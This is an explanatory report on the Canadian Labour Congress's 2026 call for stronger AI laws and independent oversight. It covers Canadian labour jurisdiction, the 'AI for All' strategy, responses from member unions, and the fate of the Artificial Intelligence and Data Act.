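# The Canadian Labour Congress's 2026 Demands for Stronger AI Laws and Independent Oversight

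## The Canadian Labour Congress, federal labour law and the national AI strategy

The Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) is Canada's largest federation of unions. On 4 June 2026 the federal government published a national AI strategy called AI for All. The CLC's *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government's AI strategy* (2026), a short press release issued the same day, welcomed the government's approach and asked for tougher AI laws, independent oversight, safeguards against surveillance and discrimination, and more say for unions over the use of AI. How far those requests could get depends partly on what a union federation and a union can each do that the other can't, and on how Canada divides the power to make labour law.

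### The CLC and its member unions

Two rival federations, the Trades and Labor Congress of Canada and the Canadian Congress of Labour, merged to form the Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) on 23 April 1956. Quebec's Catholic unions stayed out. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canadian Labour Congress*, CLC leaders helped found the New Democratic Party in 1961, and the link between the two has lasted. In *The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), a brief to a House of Commons committee, the CLC said it brought together more than 50 national and international unions, 12 provincial and territorial federations of labour and over 100 local labour councils, and spoke for over 3 million workers.

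The CLC represents most of organized labour in Canada. Unifor, a large private-sector union, and the Teamsters are outside it, according to *CLC Convention backs Palestine and Cuba solidarity* (2026), an account of the CLC's May 2026 convention in the socialist newspaper People's Voice. Bruske told delegates at the convention that she was hopeful Unifor would ask to rejoin.

More than 2,000 delegates attended that convention, in Winnipeg, and re-elected Bea Bruske as president and Lily Chang as secretary-treasurer, according to the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) *National President's Report, March 2026* (2026). Bruske has led the CLC since 2021. The CLC biography *Bea Bruske* traces her union career to 1987, when she and her co-workers at a Manitoba grocery chain spent 125 days on a picket line. Chang spent over three decades at a CUPE local before taking charge of the CLC's finances.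 She also sits on the Governing Body of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, according to *Lily Chang*, a CLC profile that predates the 2026 vote.

The CLC lobbies governments, while its member unions handle collective bargaining. The Canadian Labour Congress' *Constitution* (2021), as amended by delegates in 2017, says the organization's purposes include working for laws that protect workers' rights and speaking for labour on national and international issues. It also commits the CLC to respect the autonomy of every affiliate, and forbids affiliates to disrupt each other's established bargaining relationships. A union that wants a contract clause on software that sets shifts, for example, negotiates it with the employer. The CLC asks governments for rules that would apply whether or not workers had won such a clause.

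The CLC recently lobbied, for example, on Bill C-39, a 2026 federal bill that would change the rules on strikes. According to news releases listed alongside the CLC's *Statement of the Trade Union NGOs (TUNGO) at the closure of COP31* (2026), Bruske appeared before the House of Commons committee on the bill in October, and the organization mobilized on Parliament Hill in November. Some in the movement dislike this approach. People's Voice, which wants mass mobilization instead, reported that roughly a third of delegates in Winnipeg voted against one part of the leadership's action plan because they found it too tame.

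The CLC has long been concerned with technology. Its constitution contains a "Charter of Labour Rights", and the second right listed is to bargain collectively on "all matters arising from technological change". The charter also includes the right to training or retraining paid for by employers and government, and the right to strike during a contract over a matter the contract does not cover. The charter states what the CLC thinks workers should have, but it does not bind employers. Turning these rights into legal duties requires legislation from whichever legislature has jurisdiction.

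### Federal and provincial labour law

Labour relations in Canada usually fall under provincial law. Canada's founding constitutional statute, the Constitution Act, 1867, divides powers between Parliament and the provinces without assigning labour relations to either. A court case from the 1920s settled the matter. The Toronto Electric Commission, which ran the city's light, heat and power system, was in a dispute with its employees, and the federal government set up a conciliation board at the employees' request. According to *Federal Jurisdiction over Labour Relations* by the legal scholar F. R. Scott (1960), the Commission went to court to stop the board, arguing that Parliament had no authority to pass the Industrial Disputes Investigation Act, the law used to create it.

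The Commission won in 1925, when the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Canada, struck the Act down. According to Canadian Course Readings' *Toronto Electric Commissioners v. Snider, 1925*, the court reasoned that the Act dealt directly with the civil rights of employers and employees within a province, which fall under provincial jurisdiction. Courts have followed the ruling since. A 2019 Saskatchewan labour board decision, excerpted in Alexi's *Does the federal government have jurisdiction over labour relations?*, treats labour relations as presumptively provincial, with federal authority only "by way of exception".

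The exception covers industries that Ottawa regulates for other reasons, mostly because they cross provincial borders or the constitution puts them under Parliament. The Government of Canada's *List of federally regulated industries and workplaces* includes airlines and airports, banks, ports and marine shipping, grain elevators, certain activities of First Nations band councils, and most federal Crown corporations (state-owned companies), such as Canada Post. Railways and telecommunications are federally regulated too. Hospitals, schools, shops, restaurants, city governments and nearly all factories are not.

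In its list of strikes between March and June 2026, CUPE labels only one dispute as federal, involving 20 flight attendants at Pascan Aviation, a small airline. The same list includes 6,441 workers at the City of Montreal and a wave of nursing-home strikes in Nova Scotia that grew to roughly 3,600 people.

The CLC has provincial federations because provincial governments regulate most labour relations. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Trade Unions* explains that this has made the federations especially important in Canada. If the CLC wins a demand in Ottawa, it may have to win it again in each province.

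### The Canada Labour Code and its reach

For the workplaces that do fall to Ottawa, the main statute is the Canada Labour Code. The Labour Program's *Consultation Document* (2026), from the federal office that administers the Code, describes its three main parts:

- **Part I** governs collective bargaining: how unions and employers negotiate, how they resolve disputes, and when they may strike or lock workers out.
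- **Part II** is about preventing accidents, injuries and occupational disease.
- **Part III** sets labour standards, the minimum conditions of employment that apply whether or not a worker has a union.

A single piece of software can raise issues under all three parts of the Code. Suppose a bank installs a system that monitors call-centre staff and sets their pace. Part I governs whether the union can force a negotiation over it. Part II applies if the pace makes people ill, and Part III may determine what the bank owes an employee it dismisses on the system's recommendation. The Labour Program has started to make some of these connections. When it consulted on changes to the Code in April and May 2026, it asked how Part II should deal with hazards including the use of AI, and what training would help workers affected by AI and automation.

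The Labour Program estimates that as of late 2024 the Code covered about 22,000 employers and 1,060,000 employees in the federally regulated private sector. Those employees make up a little over 6% of the Canadian workforce, or about one employee in sixteen. This share is based on another Labour Program count for 2024, which puts federally regulated employees at a rounded 1.0 million, or 5.8% of the workforce, and so implies a total workforce of about 17.2 million. The two counts differ more on employers, 22,000 against 18,500, but this hardly affects the share. Transportation accounts for 37% of the federal group, banks for 28%, telecommunications and broadcasting for 12%, and postal and courier services for 10%.

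Part II covers somewhat more workers because it also protects the federal public service. The Government of Canada's *Occupational Health and Safety Provisions of the Canada Labour Code (Part II)* gives an older figure of about 1.3 million employees, or 8% of Canadian workers. Either way, more than nine in ten workers are not covered.

Even if all 1,060,000 of those private-sector employees belonged to CLC unions, they would make up only about a third of the 3 million workers the CLC represents. The real fraction must be well below that, partly because Canadian bank staff rarely belong to any union. So if Parliament amended the Code to give workers a say over every automated scheduling system, a nurse in Halifax or an autoworker in Windsor would not benefit directly.

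This limit applies to federal *labour* law. A federal statute on another subject, such as the safety of AI products or the handling of commercial data, rests on different constitutional powers and could in principle cover workers whom the Code cannot. But it would not be an employment law, and its benefits for workers would be partly a side effect.

### What the government published in June 2026

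AI for All was expected at the end of 2025 but arrived late, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). The government had consulted the public in October 2025, received more than 11,000 submissions, and had advice from a 28-member expert task force. In the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), AI minister Evan Solomon names labour groups among the many groups the government heard from.

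In the strategy, the government argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they adopt it, and will adopt it only if they trust it. At present they mostly don't trust it. The government cites an international survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. Canadians split almost evenly on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%). Only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025.

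On this view, protection is valuable in large part because it makes people willing to adopt AI. A union would treat protection as the goal and adoption as something to allow on the right terms. In its 2023 brief, the Canadian Labour Congress (CLC) had already called the government's past emphasis on competitiveness and commercialization "lopsided". People who hold either view can still support many of the same measures, which may be why the CLC could welcome the strategy and ask for more in the same statement.

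The strategy has six pillars:

1. **Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy.** New privacy and online safety laws, more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a certification program for trustworthy products.
2. **Empowering Canadians.** Free AI training, job placements, and a "pro-worker" approach in which AI supports human expertise instead of displacing it.
3. **Powering shared prosperity.** Help for businesses to adopt AI, including $500 million in financing through the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and another $500 million through regional agencies.
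4. **Building a sovereign foundation.** A public supercomputer, large data centres under Canadian control, and shared health data.
5. **Scaling Canadian champions.** A $500 million growth fund that can take ownership stakes in AI companies, and $700 million toward computing power for smaller firms.
6. **Building partnerships.** Chiefly the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026.

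The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the short version for the public, calls the third pillar "Powering AI adoption" instead of "shared prosperity". That name fairly describes what most of the pillar's money is for.

Three targets got most of the attention, and all of them are softer than they look.

The government wants business adoption to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. The 12% figure comes from Statistics Canada, which also found that 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026. That would be a gain of 2.5 points in a year, and reaching 60% would then take more than twice that pace every year. But the target is for businesses to have "adopted AI tools", which is vaguer than using AI to produce goods or services. Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI, so under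 a loose enough definition, businesses are already much closer to the target.

The Government of Canada sets a target of "up to 250,000" new jobs by 2031 in the list of outcomes near the front, but projects "over 250,000" in the chapter on skills. Neither passage compares the number with an estimate of jobs lost.

The strategy also targets a 3% increase in GDP from higher labour productivity, "representing nearly $200 billion", but sets no date for it. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year and 3% of that is about $100 billion. The larger figure may be a total over several years, but the government does not explain. It is also unclear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. Elsewhere in the document, the government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year even before the strategy has any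 effect. If hours worked stayed the same, that alone would add 3% to GDP in about three to ten years.

AI for All is a policy document, and the law firm Torys told employers in its own *AI for All* (2026) that the strategy creates no new employment law obligations. Much of its effect on workplaces will depend on the legislation, standards and program details that follow. Torys did advise unionized employers to check whether AI-driven changes to duties, staffing, scheduling or monitoring might trigger existing consultation, notice or bargaining obligations.

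## What the Congress said on 4 June 2026 and how other unions responded

The CLC's reply to AI for All was about 110 words. Several of its member unions replied at greater length and much less warmly.

### Three paragraphs, four demands

The Canadian Labour Congress starts by noting that AI is changing work for millions of Canadians, and then makes four demands in one sentence:

1. stronger AI laws;
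2. independent oversight;
3. protections against surveillance and discrimination;
4. a greater role for unions in shaping how AI is used.

The second paragraph adds concerns about job security and the risk that AI will deepen existing inequalities, "especially for women and marginalized workers". The CLC makes no specific request about either. It wants AI developed and deployed in ways that "address growing concerns about job security", which is weaker than asking anyone to protect jobs, because a government could address those concerns with reassurance alone.

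In the last paragraph, the CLC welcomes the government's "proactive approach to this issue" and says it looks forward to working with the government. It does not mention AI for All by name, cite any of the strategy's six pillars, or name a bill, agency or deadline. The CLC calls for "stronger" laws but does not say which existing law is too weak, or whether the privacy and online safety laws promised in the strategy would partly meet its demand.

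This makes it hard to hold the government to the statement. If Parliament passed a modest privacy bill, ministers could call it a stronger AI law and the CLC could call it a disappointment, and both descriptions would be consistent with the 4 June statement. To find out what the CLC wants, one has to look at its earlier statements and the positions it had adopted.

### The task force and the 2023 testimony

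The CLC has worked on the subject since at least 2022, when it set up a Task Force on Automation and Artificial Intelligence. In its 2023 brief on AIDA, the CLC said the task force would study their effects on employment, job design, inequality, and human and labour rights. The task force's members came from public- and private-sector unions in a range of industries.

Chris Roberts, a national director at the CLC, described the task force to the House of Commons human resources committee on 1 November 2023, the first day of the committee's study of AI and the labour force. The transcript, in *HUMA Committee Meeting* (House of Commons of Canada, 2023), is a much better guide to the CLC's thinking than the June statement, even though Roberts's five minutes ran out partway through the recommendations.

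Roberts did not oppose AI, and said many workers were optimistic that it could take over simple, repetitive tasks and leave them more time for skilled ones. Marguerita Lane, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gave the committee some evidence for this. In a 2022 OECD survey, workers who used AI were overwhelmingly positive about its effect on things like job satisfaction, although most also said it had increased the pace of their work. The survey covered only manufacturing and finance and mostly predates the spread of generative AI, so it is weak evidence about nurses or civil servants in 2026.

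For Roberts, the important questions were who decides how employers use AI and who gets the gains. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, had told the committee that Canada badly needed the extra productivity from AI. Roberts answered that if all the gains went to the owners of AI systems and the firms deploying them, the lowest earners' incomes would not rise. Carbonneau conceded the point about distribution but said that a less productive country has fewer resources to distribute.

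Roberts's worries were more concrete than anything in the June statement:

- Employers were using AI to hire, evaluate, promote, discipline and dismiss people.
- Digital platforms were cutting off gig workers arbitrarily, through algorithms that nobody had to answer for.
- Airports and other workplaces were using facial and voice recognition.
- Port workers already faced arbitrary decisions on security clearances, and pattern-recognition software could make those decisions worse.
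- Performers feared losing control of their names, images and likenesses.

Parliament could act on the port and airport examples through the Canada Labour Code, but most gig work falls to the provinces.

The main thing Roberts asked for was a say. Workers wanted employers to inform and consult them when introducing AI, and they wanted access to training. Roberts also asked for a plan for regulating AI at work, and for a representative advisory council, complaining that the existing federal council on AI consisted only of industry figures and academics. (The government convened a separate council with union members in September 2026.)

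When a Liberal member, Chad Collins, asked what transparency rules Parliament should write, Roberts suggested copying the law on hazardous chemicals. Workers already have a right to know when an employer brings a potentially dangerous substance into the workplace. They could also have a right to be told in advance about an AI system likely to cause major disruption, then to ask questions, be consulted, and retrain if their work changes. Under the proposal, the employer could still go ahead over the union's objections. Roberts did not say who would decide which systems were disruptive enough to qualify.

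Collins also asked which AI issues should be left to collective bargaining and which should be governed by law. Roberts did not specify, but said unions would welcome "a managed introduction of new technologies". Roberts had told another member earlier that good contract clauses can set a standard for laws covering everyone, and that workers without unions would also need changes in statute and regulation.

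The committee reported in 2024. It identified worker and privacy protections as major concerns, as the Saskatoon radio station CKOM reported.

### The resolution in Winnipeg

By May 2026 the CLC was asking for much more than Roberts had. The agenda for its Winnipeg convention included a composite resolution on AI that merged seven resolutions. In its report to delegates, the CLC set out work for itself and a long list of demands for governments.

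Inside the labour movement, the CLC would:

- set up a committee on AI and workers' data, where member unions meet regularly to discuss arbitration cases, bargaining trends and research, and to share contract language;
- help unions negotiate enforceable AI protections, partly by drafting model clauses;
- develop an AI policy that protects workers and jobs, corrects for discriminatory bias, and ensures transparency and meaningful human review;
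- support training for workers on AI, including the risks of job loss, surveillance, discrimination, management by algorithm and privatization;
- support union education on AI-facilitated sexual violence as a workplace health and safety issue, and affirm that innovation must not come at the expense of dignity or bodily autonomy.

It would also campaign on the dangers of AI for workers, and lobby governments at all levels. The laws and policies it would seek include:

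- mandatory training by employers who bring in AI tools;
- liability for companies whose AI tools harm people and threaten democracy, whether they developed, sold or maintained them;
- transparency, informed consent, worker control and fair compensation;
- effective data protection, and well-enforced restrictions to protect privacy and human rights, including labour rights;
- a right to information and consultation in advance;
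- a rule that AI "cannot be used to replace, monitor, or exploit workers", and that its use must be subject to collective bargaining;
- a right to a human explanation, and to appeal, when someone uses AI to make an important decision;
- impact assessments that test AI systems for unfair outcomes on every ground protected by human rights law;
- cooperation among AI regulators, privacy commissioners, human rights bodies and consumer protection agencies, so that harmful systems never launch;
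- publicly owned and operated AI systems and digital infrastructure, to protect public services from privatization;
- a federal law criminalizing AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual explicit imagery, with regulatory oversight, transparency and liability for technology companies.

The CLC's report to delegates gives only the resolutions committee's recommendation of "concurrence", meaning a yes vote. Delegates passed the AI resolution on the first day, 11 May, according to MoveUP's *Recap* (2026), a running account of the convention by a local of the union COPE. The *Recap* marks the resolution as including material that MoveUP or COPE had submitted. It notes an amendment to a resolution on Palestine later in the week but none to the AI resolution, so delegates probably passed the AI text as printed.

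Delegates may not have examined the resolution closely. MoveUP lists it as one of five passed on the first day, all on broad subjects. People's Voice complained that the organizers had combined resolutions into long, sometimes contradictory composites, which made individual points hard to debate, and had cut speaking time to three minutes.

The AI resolution contradicts itself. Taken literally, its rule against using AI to replace, monitor or exploit workers would ban every system that monitors staff, including one that warns a trucker who is falling asleep. But the same clause requires AI to be subject to collective bargaining, and there would be little to bargain over if the law had already banned the main uses. Delegates most likely wanted strict limits and a strong union role in setting them, and did not draft the clause with legal precision.

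The convention also adopted action plans for the next three years. One of them, "We Build Worker Power", has a passage on AI that is easier to turn into law. The Canadian Labour Congress' *Convention Action Plan* (2026) calls for "rights and protections" on electronic monitoring, which implies that some monitoring will continue. It also calls for workers' rights to know about new technology and negotiate over it, control over their personal data, image and voice, training when technology transforms or displaces their work, and limits on the intensification of work. Elsewhere, the plans call for a ban on using algorithms to set discriminatory wages for particular workers.

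This was the plan that roughly a third of delegates opposed as too tame, though People's Voice reports no objection to its AI passage.

Three of the four June demands have clear counterparts in these texts, but the demand for independent oversight does not. The resolution calls for cooperation among regulators and, in the part on sexual imagery, "regulatory oversight" of technology companies, but it does not require any overseer to be independent. The AI passage in the action plan does not mention an oversight body. On this point, the June statement went beyond what delegates had just adopted, without explaining what independent oversight meant.

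The 4 June statement was milder on nearly everything else. In the action plan, the CLC accused many firms of seeing AI as a chance to capture workers' knowledge and data before replacing them, and called this "unacceptable". The Canadian Labour Congress' *Thousands of union activists rally to protect Canadian jobs, improve working conditions* (2026) quoted Bruske as saying on 14 May that employers were using AI and algorithms "to increase insecurity and weaken protections on the job". The 4 June statement, also issued in Bruske's name, did not mention employers.

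### Harsher replies from member unions

The CLC wrote that Canada's unions were "united" in making the four demands. The unions broadly agreed on the demands, but they disagreed about whether to welcome the strategy.

The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC) represents over 80,000 professionals, most of them federal employees. Its press release, *"AI for all" holds little for public sector workers* (2026), also came out on 4 June. The union objected that the government had not said how many federal jobs AI might change or eliminate, guaranteed dedicated retraining for affected workers, or committed to consulting unions before bringing AI into federal workplaces. It asked for all three, along with independent oversight, before the government expanded AI any further.

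PIPSC has described that oversight more specifically than the CLC. In a separate list of demands, it asks for an independent regulator covering all government use of AI, including use on the government's own staff. It also wants union seats on the federal AI advisory committee, which it says has only science and business representatives. Roberts made much the same complaint in 2023.

CUPE, the country's largest union, was angrier. In *Liberal AI strategy puts Big Tech ahead of workers*, it accused the government of favouring billionaires' profits over workers and the public. It found nothing in the strategy to strengthen income support for people who lose their jobs to AI, and no assurance that workers' privacy and data rights would be protected. Its president, Mark Hancock, said algorithms that nobody can see or challenge will end up managing workers "if the government doesn't put up guardrails."

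The government had passed over specific requests from CUPE. In a March brief to a Senate committee, CUPE (2026) had asked for laws requiring transparency, consultation and negotiation when employers introduce AI. It had also asked for bias audits and for limits on invasive monitoring and on algorithmic decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. HCAMag's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*, an article in a trade publication for human resources managers, lists three other requests from CUPE and other labour groups that were left out of the strategy: that employers retrain workers displaced by AI, that they notify unions before deploying it, and that companies receiving public money not cut jobs.

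The National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) published the most careful critique on 9 June. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), the union agrees with the government's stated aim that workers should help shape how AI enters their workplaces, and argues that they should do so through collective bargaining. But it found nothing in the strategy to strengthen labour law or make unions easier to form, and no change to employment standards to stop employers using AI to spy on staff. The government had promised legislation in several areas, but without timelines or details.

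NUPGE also argued that "sovereign" AI infrastructure needs public ownership, because a foreign buyer could take over a private Canadian company. Even without a takeover, US law could force a Canadian company with a presence in the United States to hand over data stored in Canada. Delegates in Winnipeg had also endorsed public ownership, but it is missing from the CLC's statement.

The complaints about missing employment rules are well supported. They match the advice Torys gave employers, and HCAMag reported that the strategy does not mention mandatory duties for employers and that there is no firm timeline for legislation. AI minister Evan Solomon acknowledged to reporters that the government had estimated job gains but not job losses, saying the losses were too difficult to predict. CUPE's point about privacy is less clearly supported. The government promised stronger protection for personal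 information, but whether that helps people at work will depend on the bill.

The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), another union of mostly federal workers, followed on 12 June. It complained that the strategy did not address job replacement, surveillance or accountability. In its own contract talks with the government, PSAC was proposing a full ban on automated systems that make or support decisions on hiring, discipline or working conditions. It also wanted limits on electronic tracking and a guarantee that employees would not be personally liable for an AI tool's mistakes. PSAC overstated support for risk-based regulation when it wrote that the federal consultation produced 11,000 submissions calling for it. That is roughly the total number of submissions, and HCAMag reported only that many respondents wanted strict regulation.

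### Why the CLC may have been milder

The CLC did not explain its tone, so the reasons offered here are inferences.

The simplest explanation, that a federation has to find words all its member unions can accept, probably accounts for only a little of the vagueness. Delegates from those same unions had passed a detailed and far tougher text only 24 days earlier, and the CLC could have quoted it. Haste doesn't explain much either, since PIPSC listed specific gaps on the same day.

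Access to ministers is a more likely explanation for the CLC's restraint. Bruske chaired the federal Union-Led Advisory Table, a group of 15 labour leaders that met from December 2023 to October 2024 to advise on skills and job transitions, including those caused by automation (Government of Canada, 2025). In spring 2026 the CLC also made a submission to the government's consultation on the Canada Labour Code. An organization that expects to be consulted when officials draft the rules has a reason not to attack the government on the first day. PIPSC and PSAC are in a different position because the government that wrote the strategy also employs most of their members. For them, a promise to adopt AI faster is partly a statement of management's plans.

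People's Voice explains the leadership's conduct in general less charitably, as a "lobbying-first approach". The newspaper is partisan, and its claim that most delegates see lobbying as ineffective is hard to reconcile with its own report that about two-thirds of them voted for the plan it criticizes. Still, the June statement does read like lobbying.

The CLC is willing to fight this government. By late October, Canadian labour leaders were setting up what the CLC called a "war room" against Prime Minister Mark Carney's proposed strike restrictions in Bill C-39. A bill that limits the right to strike threatens every union directly and has a parliamentary timetable. In June, the CLC had no bill to oppose in AI for All, and it still hoped to influence laws that had yet to be written.

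## Stronger AI laws

The CLC asked for stronger AI laws without saying what kind. The phrase could mean a general AI statute, privacy and online safety laws that also cover AI, or labour law applied to AI at work.

Suppose an airline buys software that ranks job applicants and flags baggage handlers for discipline. A general AI statute could require the developer and the airline to test the software for bias before it is used. Privacy law would restrict the personal data the airline feeds into it. Labour law would determine whether the airline has to tell the union about the software, and what a handler can do after being fired based on its output. A government can strengthen any one of these three areas of law without changing the others, and AI for All promises new law in only one of them.

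| Kind of law | What Canada has | What AI for All promises |
|---|---|---|
| General AI statute | None | None |
| Privacy and online safety law that also covers AI | An older privacy statute for businesses and another for the federal government, but no general online safety law | A new consumer privacy law, new online safety laws, and further review of the government's own privacy statute |
| Labour law applied to AI | The Canada Labour Code, whose technological change provisions can require notice and bargaining, and the provinces' own labour laws | No changes |

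### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came closest to a general AI law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill also contained a new consumer privacy law and a tribunal for privacy cases.

AIDA was meant to reduce harm and "biased output" from AI systems it called high-impact. Companies would have had to assess the risks of their systems from the start of development. The Act would also have banned building or using AI with illegally obtained personal information, and let the minister demand a company's records. A commissioner inside the industry department would have administered it.

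The bill did not define "high-impact". If Parliament passed the Act, the government would then write regulations setting out which systems it covered and most of what companies had to do about them. There is a decent reason for this approach, since AI changes quickly and a cabinet can update regulations much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But it meant that MPs, companies and unions spent over a year arguing about the law without knowing which systems it would cover, including whether it would apply to a program that screens résumés.

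François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, tried to fix this in September 2023 by proposing amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, starting with decisions about employment. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), a union of federal economists, translators and other professionals, called this a step forward in its 2024 brief, *Recommendations on Canada’s first legislation addressing artificial intelligence*. But it objected that the amendments still overlooked harm to people who work with AI or under it, for example when an employer uses AI to push up productivity.

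The amendments also arrived late. The committee studying the bill had held nine more meetings by the time the minister formally submitted the text, so some experts had testified about a version the government was already replacing. By then, a coalition of 45 organizations, experts and academics had asked the minister to remove AIDA from C-27. Champagne said the government had held more than 300 meetings on the bill. The committee asked for the list, and CAPE reported that most of the meetings were with industry and only 28 involved academics.

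Bill C-27, which contained both AIDA and a privacy reform, died unfinished when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, as Gowling WLG records. Parliament never voted the bill down, but its death left Canada without any broad federal law on AI, as Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* points out.

### What the CLC wanted AIDA to do

In its November 2023 brief, the Canadian Labour Congress welcomed the attempt to regulate AI but asked for a much broader Act that would also cover the government. AIDA exempted products and services under the control of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment (the electronic spy agency), and let the government exempt other departments by regulation. The CLC argued that these agencies pose some of the greatest risks to privacy and human rights, and that the state runs many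 of the highest-stakes systems, in immigration, benefits and policing.

Champagne answered that federal departments already follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule that requires them to publish an impact assessment for software that makes administrative decisions. CAPE replied that the government had reported more than 300 AI projects by its third review of the directive, in 2022, but the public could find only 14 assessments. Some of those projects probably needed no assessment because they made no decisions about anyone. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the directive was either very narrow or poorly followed.

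In its brief, the CLC also asked for a lower threshold of harm, with AIDA's purpose clause changed from preventing "serious harm" to preventing "harm". It also wanted the Act to address real harms and discrimination from systems that did not count as high-impact. This would matter to workers because software that gives someone slightly worse shifts every week could cost that person a lot of money over several years without ever causing a harm that a court would call serious. But nearly all software harms somebody a little, and the CLC did not say what duties the owner of a low-risk system would face. A full audit of every scheduling tool would cost far more than a duty to explain decisions on request.

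The CLC also wanted the Act to recognize harm to groups and to society, and gave the environment and Canadian democracy as examples. Group harm matters a great deal at work. If a hiring program marks women down by a few points, no single applicant can easily show that this is why she wasn't hired, but thousands of applicants together can show a pattern. AIDA's rules on biased output might have covered this case. Harm to democracy is harder to write into an enforceable rule, because a regulator would have to decide how much of it each company had caused.

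The CLC complained that the government had introduced AIDA without publicly consulting unions or civil society. Like Roberts, it asked for a representative advisory council, and it wanted this to be permanent. It also noted that the bill required no assessment of a system's effects on human rights or privacy.

Some of the brief was out of date almost as soon as the CLC submitted it. The CLC correctly said that the bill before Parliament left "high-impact" undefined, but Champagne had already announced a definition. The CLC's objections about the security agencies and union consultation still applied in January 2024, when CAPE repeated them.

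Even with all these changes, AIDA would not have given unions any bargaining rights. But the bill relied on Parliament's power over trade across provincial and national borders, so it could have set rules for hiring software sold to a Halifax hospital, which the Canada Labour Code cannot cover.

### Narrower bills in its place

AI for All does not mention a successor to AIDA. In the strategy, the Government of Canada promises "a safety-first approach grounded in law" and then commits to these legal changes:

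- a consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy, more control for people over their data, and protection for children's information;
- online safety laws, including legal tools against deepfakes and rules to make chatbots safe;
- a continued review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information.

It also promises to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation, and to work on transparency measures such as watermarks on AI-generated content. The law firm Blakes found it unclear whether the government had prepared any legislation on transparency. Other measures in the same chapter, such as a certification label for trustworthy AI products, could go ahead without a new law.

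The government says it will protect vulnerable groups from "algorithmic biases" and acknowledges that AI will make important decisions about hiring, but it does not say which law would apply to a biased hiring decision. DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, concluded that AI rules would probably come piecemeal, through several statutes.

NUPGE complained on 9 June that the promised laws had no timelines. The government then introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June (Parliament of Canada, *C-34*, 2026) and Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy law for businesses, on 15 June (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). C-34 would regulate social media and AI chatbots and ban children under 16 from social media, according to the privacy law blog post *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access* (2026). Neither bill is a new AIDA, and Gowling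 WLG notes that C-36 has no part on AI like the one in C-27.

AI minister Evan Solomon presented these bills as the government's answer to distrust of AI. Osman (2026) reported in The Logic, a business news site, that Solomon thought the bills gave the government the tools it needed, but that many of their measures would not take effect for years. MPs could not begin work on the bills until 21 September, and CKOM reported that the new regulator was expected to take another 18 months to set up. So even if both bills had become law by the end of 2026, the regulator would not have been ready until the middle of 2028.

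Parts of C-34 also defer decisions, as AIDA did. Michael Geist, an internet law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in a post on the autumn debate, "Regulator First, Rules Later", that the government wanted to create a regulator before working out what that regulator would do. In April, Geist (2026) had told a Senate committee that Canada needed an AI Transparency Act, which would be a modest general AI law. The government has not taken up the proposal.

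Public pressure for regulation grew sharply in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace of development. At a conference in Montreal, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" but did not announce a bill, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international "technology stability board" modelled on the one that monitors the financial system. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that in November, Solomon was still saying that Canadians' safety, privacy and data were the government's top priority.

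The government does not appear to have introduced a general AI bill by early December 2026. The autumn's debate was mostly about whether the most powerful models might cause a catastrophe. A law to reduce that risk could be worth having and still do nothing for a baggage handler who gets unfair shifts from a scheduling program.

### Does regulation lead to trust, and trust to adoption?

The government defends regulation mainly as a way to build trust. "Trust is not a brake on innovation", it writes in the strategy. Someone who wants rules before wide adoption can borrow the argument, which goes like this:

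1. Canadians distrust AI.
2. Laws that a regulator can enforce would make them trust it more.
3. If people and businesses trusted AI more, they would use it more.
4. So the government should have enforceable rules in place before it pushes for wide adoption.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Canada ranked 42nd out of 47 countries for trust in AI in the study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and the Government of Canada reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The ranking slightly exaggerates the problem, because the same study found that people in richer countries generally trust AI less than people in emerging economies do. General distrust is also weak evidence of how people feel about AI at work, since someone may fear deepfakes but be happy with the software that plans their delivery route.

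The second premise is plausible, but the government's strategy offers no evidence for it, such as a survey of trust before and after a country passed an AI or privacy law. Canadians do have reasons to want better enforcement. DLA Piper cites a federal privacy commissioner's report of nearly 700 data breaches affecting more than 20 million Canadians and a 109% rise in complaints in one year. But Canada has had a privacy law for businesses since 2000, and trust in AI is still low. A supporter of the premise can fairly answer that this law is barely enforceable, since the commissioner cannot fine companies for breaking the law's privacy rules.

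Quebec might offer a better test. It already has transparency duties for automated decisions, as a witness told a parliamentary committee (House of Commons, 2025). If enforceable law raises trust, Quebecers' trust in AI should have risen faster than other Canadians' since those duties took effect. The comparison would be rough, because Quebec differs from the rest of Canada in many other ways, but it would give more evidence than the strategy does.

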